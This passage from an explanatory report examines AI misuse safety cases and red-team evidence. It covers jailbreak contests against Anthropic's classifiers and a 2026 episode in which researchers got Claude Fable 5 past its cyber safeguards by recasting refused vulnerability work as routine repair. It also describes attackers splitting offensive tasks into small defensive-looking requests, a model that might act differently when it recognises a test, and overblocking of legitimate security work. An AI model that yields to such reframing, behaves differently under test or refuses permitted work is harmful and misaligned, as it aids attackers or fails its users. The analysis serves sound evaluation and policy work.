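A defeater is a reason to doubt some step in the case. If a researcher gets the pump to accept a forged command, the claim is false. If the testers attacked last year's software, the claim may be true but the evidence is about the wrong version. Even if the diagram and the test are both sound, the conclusion may not follow, because an attacker might steal the key that produces the signatures. The manufacturer has to answer each defeater with new evidence, a better design or a narrower claim. A reviewer who had only the penetration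 test report might never think to ask about the key.

### Turning red-team hours into expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full argument of this kind for an AI assistant. Clymer works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several of his co-authors work at AISI. The imaginary developer in the paper claims that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than some threshold, T, to the harm expected each year. It cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because its tests have shown that the model could help people cause large-scale harm.

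The potential misusers in the safety case are "novices", who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers to the requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the time spent. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the model's answer without safeguards. Red-teamers keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, but the developer adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

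This red-team report gives the hours an attack takes, much as chip evaluators score the effort an attack would require, whereas most red-team reports give a success rate or a list of failures.

In the second step, the developer converts hours into harm:

expected yearly harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm done by a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for a novice who spends time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attempts. The developer calculates the harm with the safeguarded assistant and without any assistant, and the difference is what the assistant adds. (In the printed formula for the world without an assistant, Clymer and colleagues use the success curve for the unprotected assistant, apparently by mistake.)

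The safety case derives the curve for the safeguarded assistant by stretching the unprotected assistant's curve over a longer time. Suppose a novice could make 200 useful requests in 40 days without safeguards, and the red team's results imply that getting 200 answers past the safeguards would take another 80 days. The novice would then need 120 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 40.

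The table works through an example with invented numbers. The last four columns give the chance of success.

| Novice gives up after | Share of attempts | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Safeguards triple the time | Safeguards double the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 60 days | 25% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 120 days | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
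| Average | | 0.075% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.59% |

With 20 attempts a year and 100 deaths per success, novices would kill an average of 1.5 people a year without the assistant and 44 with an unprotected one. If the safeguards triple the time, novices would kill 4 people a year, so the assistant adds 2.5 deaths a year, which is acceptable if T is 5. If the safeguards only double the time, the assistant adds about 10 deaths a year and the safety case fails.

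The third step continues for as long as the assistant is on sale. The red team keeps attacking, searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on the black market, as a novice could. If the estimated harm is on track to exceed T, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

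### What would defeat each step

| Step | What the developer assumes | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the threat | The assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one route | Experts misuse it, or novices find a second route |
| Writing the requests | The test requests are like those novices would make | Novices can manage with easier questions |
| Measuring the effort | Red-teamers are more skilled than novices, and as well equipped and motivated | Contractors get bored, or own shares in the developer |
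| Relying on the test | The model behaves the same way in the test and in use | The model recognises the test and refuses more often |
| Calculating the harm | The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | The assistant encourages more people to try |
| Responding in time | The developer notices a new jailbreak and acts within a month | The people who find it keep it secret, or the harm takes only days |
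| Keeping the safeguards | They stay at least as strong as in the test | The developer relaxes a filter because customers complain |

Clymer and colleagues answer several of these. They would bar red-teamers from owning shares in the developer, pay them for success, and drop those who do much worse than the others. They concede that their method doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and leave those as an open problem.

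Their answer to the concern that a model may behave differently in tests is weaker. They argue that a model is unlikely to fake good behaviour in order to help novices later, which seems right. But a model that recognises a test can refuse more carefully without any such aim, and the red team would then overestimate the effort needed to misuse the model in real use. A filter that runs as a separate program is probably less exposed to this problem than the model's own refusals.

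The simulation also assumes that a newly released jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. This is doubtful, since a working jailbreak posted on a forum could attract people who would never have looked for one. The only evidence listed for the harm calculation's assumptions and inputs is "expert assessment". The red team's hours are therefore by far the best-supported part of the case, and a regulator should ask mostly about the rest.

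### Two contests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence of the kind such a case needs. Its Constitutional Classifiers check the requests to a model and the model's answers, and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and block.

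*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private contest to jailbreak a prototype. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of those invited took part actively over two months. Participants tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs and participants' own reports.

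Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report contained more than five, and no participant got more than six across all their reports.

One report at first seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced the result to a programming error that let the model continue briefly after the filter had triggered a stop. They did not count it as a universal jailbreak. That is fair for evaluating the filter, but a safety case covers the whole product, and an attacker could exploit a failure in any part of it.

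The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not sell it. Anthropic's revised version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than a model without classifiers. In an automated test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak its misuse safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part over seven days, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question related to chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

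In some ways the public challenge was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real novice would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses.

### What a regulator could have concluded

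After the first contest, a regulator could have concluded that universal jailbreaks of the prototype were hard to find. Nobody found one in 4,720 hours of work. If every hour was equally likely to succeed, then by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as about one discovery per 1,600 hours. But the regulator would have learned very little about any product that customers would use, because a filter that blocks nearly half of all traffic, as the prototype did, can stop jailbreaks more easily than one that blocks hardly any.

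The second contest showed that the safeguards were not proof against universal jailbreaks. The two results are still consistent, because the first contest had not ruled out a rate of one discovery in 3,700 hours. Anthropic revised the system between the contests, so the two groups probably attacked different versions. If the second contest had lasted five days instead of seven, participants would not have found a universal jailbreak in that one either.

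The second result is more useful for a safety case than the first because the developer can now measure the effort behind a discovery and enter it in the harm calculation. The 3,700 hours, nearly two years of full-time work for one person, would overstate that effort. The challenge lasted only 168 hours, so neither member of the winning team can have spent longer than that. Clymer and colleagues draw a separate curve for each red-teamer, which would show differences in effort that an average over all 339 participants would hide.

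Most novices could also copy a published jailbreak with almost no effort instead of discovering their own. The second contest therefore makes the safety case depend much more on how quickly the developer finds and repairs new jailbreaks. Neither contest measured this speed, so a regulator would have needed to ask Anthropic for records of how long past repairs took.

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, thought the goal of the first contest was too narrow. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply that a novice needs detailed and reliable answers at nearly every stage of a complicated process, and can't tell when an answer is wrong. This is persuasive for a weapon that takes dozens of steps to make, but less so for a person who already knows most of the steps and is stuck on two. The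 number of successful reports per question varied from 4 to more than 30, so that person's chance of getting the missing answers depends heavily on which questions they still need to ask. Clymer and colleagues count requests fulfilled per hour, which gives partial jailbreaks some weight.

### Later versions of the filters

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four versions, each with paid red-teamers and eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

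| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads the request and the answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter that passes suspicious chats to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four versions. Cunningham and colleagues describe this version as the most robust, but one jailbreak is too few to establish a ranking. If it were as vulnerable as the version before it, testers would still find no more than one high-risk jailbreak in that many attempts about 48% of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable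 as the oldest version in the table, this would happen about 12% of the time.

Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the table's third row, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A regulator who had received only the bounty results, with more than half a million attempts and no universal jailbreak, would have had no sign of these jailbreaks. The paper mentions no such discovery for the production version, but that version had received only about a third as many attempts.

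Computing requirements and convenience for customers improved much more clearly. In a month of tests on real traffic, the production version flagged 0.05% of requests, and it needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the version in the second row. These figures don't measure how well the filter stops attackers, but they support the last assumption in the safety case, because a developer has little reason to weaken a filter that uses almost no computing power and rarely annoys customers.

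### The Nimrod objection

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case not long before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had missed the fire hazard and left many other hazards unresolved. The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

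Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees this as a general weakness. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, she argued that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

The objection has some force for misuse safeguards. The developer wants to release the model, and it chooses the red team, the experts, the threshold and the inputs to the harm calculation. In the invented example, the assistant passes if safeguards triple the time an attempt takes but fails if they only double it. A developer whose assistant failed would be tempted to revisit its estimate of how many novices give up after a month.

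Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and understandable to the people operating the equipment. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming safety. Red-teaming also meets part of Leveson's demand, because participants in Anthropic's public challenge earned money only by proving the company wrong. Within a week, they had shown that a universal jailbreak could defeat its safeguards.

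Nobody pays people to attack the rest of the argument the way the red team attacks the safeguards. A regulator could require the developer to fix the threshold and the method of calculation before the red team starts. It could also appoint outsiders whose only job is to find defeaters, and publish how many they found and which ones the developer couldn't answer. Filing a red-team report without a safety case is not obviously less biased, because the developer still relies on most of the same assumptions without writing them down.

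### A model that nobody has validated

A second objection is that the calculation looks more exact than it is. Nobody has checked the harm model against real events, and this may never be possible because large-scale attacks by novices are very rare. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false. They reply that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and that the developer can choose cautious values, though they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

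Sharma and colleagues made a simpler calculation, which they present as an illustration, not an estimate. They imagined a process with many steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, based on their most successful participant. Otherwise, the attacker gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The result depends heavily on that assumption, which fails in the case that matters most, because an attacker with a universal jailbreak would get detailed answers at nearly every step.

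Researchers could validate parts of the larger model without waiting for a disaster. They could give some volunteers an assistant and others only a search engine, set both groups a harmless task about as difficult as the harmful one, and compare their progress. A regulator could test the response time by having someone use a new jailbreak on the live service without warning and measuring how long the developer takes to notice. The developer could also predict how many hours the next universal jailbreak will take to find, and publish a record of how accurate its predictions were.

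Until someone does this work, a regulator should pay less attention to the estimated harm than to how easily a change in the inputs would push it across the threshold. If the conclusion holds when each doubtful input is ten times worse, errors in the model may not matter much. If it changes when safeguards double the time instead of tripling it, the regulator needs better evidence of how much safeguards increase the time.

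### Who uses safety cases for AI

Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it aimed to build safety cases for misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes an inability case, which argues that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm, from a control case, which relies on safeguards. An inability case is simpler because the developer doesn't have to show that its safeguards will work, but it no longer applies once a model is capable of serious harm.

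OpenAI adopted the idea first for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. Measuring how long users take to get past a filter would add little to such a case, because the model itself is the possible source of harm.

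In November the company extended the practice beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that it has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company can stop a model at either review if the argument for its safety is weak. If the reviewers all work for OpenAI, though, they are open to the pressure that Leveson described, and a regulator would want to see the defeaters they considered as well as their decision.

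A safety case also goes out of date when the system changes. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes rerunning the whole red-team procedure for each deployment, and recertifying the deployment whenever the model, prompt, resources or operating rules change. The paper studies groups of AI agents that work together, not misuse by customers, but its results show why a certificate for one model may not hold for another. Chen had three copies of a model play a game in which they had to pool resources, and varied the rule for which player to eliminate if they fell short. Eliminating the richest player was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro, with an average of 9% of players lost, and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, with 58% lost.

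After editing a prompt, a developer can fairly easily run a program through 33,924 short games again, but can't easily repeat a two-month contest with 183 people. The developer could rerun automated attacks after every change and save the human contests for new models and new filters, provided the safety case answers the defeater that a smaller change may also have weakened the safeguards.

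## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted on a red-team finding about Anthropic's filters, and within hours nobody could use the company's two newest models. Three days earlier, Anthropic had published favourable test results for the same filters, and the new finding did not contradict them.

### The evidence at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards switched off, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for everyone, so its safeguards had to stop attackers from using the model's full abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of 250 attempts to turn known crashes in the Firefox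 browser into working attacks, compared with a 9% success rate for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's strongest model for general use.

A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic by reading the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second AI model, the classifier, which helps decide whether to block them. After a block, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

Several groups attacked these safeguards before the launch.

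| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some attacks with several steps |
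| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak, and about five on another technique | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

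The Hacker News reported that over 1,000 hours of external bug bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak. According to the system card, Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts, and participants attacked Opus 4.8, fitted with the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. Only the 2,000 private submissions went to Fable 5.

By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are compatible with a rate of one about every 330 hours, or two months of full-time work for one person. At that rate, 1,000 users who each attacked the model for an hour a day would find about three a day. The true rate may be far lower, and a beginner is less likely than an expert to find one in an hour. However, bounty participants could not run highly automated attacks or go back a step after a block, so in some ways they were weaker than real attackers.

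AISI's result is the most informative in the table, because its testers attacked the safeguards that customers would meet and were still making progress when Anthropic released the model. They could not yet reliably get the model through a long attack from start to finish, but were working on changes that might achieve this. AISI warned that its testing window was short and that the time taken did not measure how Fable 5's safeguards compared with others. Anthropic published all of this at launch. It also wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This was a modest claim, because Anthropic hoped to keep the model on sale for months.

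### The Amazon report and the directive

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider. Amazon researchers also tested Fable 5's safeguards, though Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune that it was unclear why they did so or when they first told Anthropic.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, read their report at Anthropic's request. The best public description of it is her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and added new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in the code but did much of the same work when they presented the task as routine repair. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026),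 the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

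The directive was an export control, a rule about which foreigners may receive a technology. It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

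An export control is a poor tool for this problem because a jailbreak works equally well for people of any nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a British hospital lost the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed such checks. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a bypass because Anthropic had already switched off the cyber safeguards for them. The vetted defenders in Project Glasswing lost their best tool because of a flaw in a product for the general public.

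The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained available only to organisations the government had approved (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

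### Two readings of one finding

A narrow jailbreak, unlike a universal one, may get the model to do only one kind of task, which may not be dangerous. A company can therefore truthfully say that nobody has found a universal jailbreak on the same day that someone gets past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and added that someone probably would eventually.

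The disagreement was over how much the bypass mattered. Moussouris came closest to denying that there had been one, arguing that the researchers had made legitimate defensive requests and that the model was right to help. But by her own account, Fable 5 refused one request and then did similar work when it was described differently, and Anthropic later also called the technique a bypass.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The Amazon report had convinced officials that jailbreaks giving users dangerous abilities were about to appear, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. If that was their reasoning, they were worried that an outside team had got past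 the safeguards by the third day, and that AISI had judged the underlying model capable of attacking small, poorly defended company networks once inside them. The particular flaws in the report would hardly have mattered to them.

This argument has some merit, but Amazon's report added little support for it. The system card, public since 9 June, already described AISI's progress against the real safeguards and Trajectory Labs' working attack on Firefox. Judging by the public descriptions, both were more serious than anything Amazon's researchers achieved. An official who considered such bypasses unacceptable had grounds to object as soon as the card appeared. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

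Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 was reported to have found. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws.

These tests are good evidence about the flaws in the report, but they don't show what the technique could do with harder ones. Amazon's researchers used flaws they already knew about, and weaker models could find them all, so the results could not have revealed any special ability in Fable 5. A better test would check whether Fable 5, using the same technique, finds flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". It may have run such a test,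 but its announcement does not describe one.

Anthropic's account also became a little less favourable. On 12 June the company mentioned only a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June it added the code that demonstrated an attack. Under the categories that Anthropic published soon afterwards, developing such code is a "high-risk" activity that Fable 5's classifiers should block. In that one case, the safeguards had therefore failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the output was harmless.

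Anthropic had also used a stricter standard at launch. It chose offensive tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would show that the safeguards had worked, not just that the model lacked skill. A tester who got Fable 5 to complete one of these tasks had found a jailbreak, even if an older model could do it too. After the Amazon report, the company stressed what attackers could gain. Both measures are useful, but a regulator who had read only the launch results would have known how often people got past the safeguards but very little about whether doing so helped them.

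### What outsiders made of it

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it, and Moussouris signed it. Kahn reported that the letter conceded that models of this class are good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that they are "not uniquely good". This is persuasive for finding flaws but less so for exploiting them, because Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. Moussouris believed that she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report, which suggests that most of the signatories had not.

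Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But according to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that administration officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. A reviewer whom the company picks during a dispute will struggle to convince the other side, however good her work is. The government and the developers could agree on a few reviewers before the next dispute and give them the evidence on the day it begins.

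Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said that the administration's record on AI showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported. The events of 12 June support his criticism. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A company cannot fix a flaw, or show that it is harmless, until it knows which flaw the government means.

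There were also milder options. Fable 5 could already pass suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent Opus 4.8 nearly all programming questions about security for a few days while both sides studied the report. That would have annoyed some customers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Governments had no agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. The Amazon report was one of at least two disputed findings that week. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker had claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

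Anthropic is now drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the companies modelled the standard on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. An early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
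|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks does the technique work on? | A single flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
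| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

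Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If someone did the same today, the model's behaviour would be the same, but the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the rating would drop to CJS-0.

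Security chips score lower as attacks on them become routine. Progress elsewhere has the opposite effect on the rating of a jailbreak, which becomes less serious when other tools catch up with the jailbroken model, because attackers no longer need it. Both rules make sense, but for a regulator, a low CJS level means only that this jailbreak adds little to the danger, which may be as great as ever.

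If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon technique gives no capability gain and is CJS-0, even though it was simple and soon became public. If the technique also works on flaws that other models cannot find, there is some gain, and the high discoverability score would raise the level. In June, the scale would have narrowed the argument, without settling it, to whether the technique works on such flaws, which testers could probably have answered within days.

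Scoring jailbreaks against the tools attackers already have also has a weakness that Anthropic's partners have little reason to fix. Each developer can cite the other developers' models as existing tools. If five companies each release a slightly stronger model every few months, every jailbreak may score low even as attackers' tools steadily improve. The comparison with existing tools is right for a decision about one model, but a regulator responsible for the whole industry also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a given date.

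The new terms have already made Anthropic's claims harder to compare. The September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for either version. This is a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak", because a universal jailbreak that experts took months to develop and kept secret would score low for discoverability and might not count as critical.

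### What "blocked in over 99% of cases" measured

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier now blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, which would be a much stronger result. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success if 1% get through, but only a 10% chance if 0.1% do. Anthropic did not give the number of trials in its announcement. By the rule of three, a claim of 99% would require about 300 trials without a failure.

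A block can also come late. In one launch test, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%) to build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only after 27 turns on average, even though nobody was trying to evade them. A regulator would want to know how much useful work the model had done before each attempt was flagged.

Even a perfect score on Amazon's technique would leave other techniques untested. Anthropic built the classifier to catch this particular behaviour, so the figure is like a report that five known attacks on a customer portal no longer work. Training a classifier on some families of jailbreak and testing it on others would give Anthropic a better guide to how well it will handle new ones.

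Somebody will probably find a way past the model's safeguards. Computer Weekly reported that AISI had found some way past those of every system it tested, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across generations of models. Trajectory Labs later spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak. However, its testers split attacks into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, and in four sessions they got a working attack after a weaker model supplied the missing parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well unaided. That is plausible for flaws that are already public, as these were, but it would be easy to check by giving a weaker model the same tasks on its own.

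The other evidence for the repaired safeguards came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". It was right for the department that had imposed the controls to run an independent test. But the verdict is in Anthropic's words, and it would be more useful to know how many hours the researchers spent, which attacks they tried and how many succeeded. The verdict also makes the government's decision hard to explain, because if the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the new classifier cannot have been the main reason the model was safe to release on 30 June but not on 12 June.

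The episode does provide one measurement that a safety case needs, the time a developer takes to repair a known bypass. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the directive, under heavy pressure and with the product off the market. This is within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow in their example. In an ordinary case, the bypass would have kept working on customers' accounts until the fix was ready, and the company might have worked more slowly.

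### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Fable 5 had annoyed security professionals from the first day. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complained that it rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post. Another veteran, Matt Suiche, said that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards.

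Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin makes many jailbreaks less dangerous, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches only requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic put most of Amazon's finding in this category.

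The company said that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News pointed out that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a mistaken one. It is also an average over all users, and someone who repairs insecure code for a living may see blocks far more often than someone who writes recipes.

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly stops innocent people. Suppose one in 10,000 programming requests comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. It would interrupt about 200 legitimate users for every attacker it stops. Halving the number of missed attackers would not be worth doubling the number of interruptions unless each attack did enormous damage.

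The new classifier made this worse. Anthropic acknowledged that it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the bypass would weaken the model for defenders, and it did. She had also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix it, which was wrong if the 99% figure is accurate. Attackers probably lost little, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws according to Anthropic's own tests.

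Anthropic changed its policy within about two months. According to its system card, Claude Opus 5 kept most of Fable 5's safeguards but allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anyone could now ask directly for most of what Amazon's researchers had obtained by rewording their request. Both models still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, where the source code is not available, because attackers do this more often than defenders. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 interrupts defensive work significantly less than Fable 5 did at launch, though still more than Opus 5.

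## What AI laws ask developers to submit

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers of the most advanced AI models to document their safety tests and share at least some of the results. Unlike the FDA's rules for insulin pumps, neither law makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model. Officials will usually read the evidence after people have started using the model, then decide whether to ask questions, demand changes or impose a fine.

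### Article 55 and the legal weight of the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

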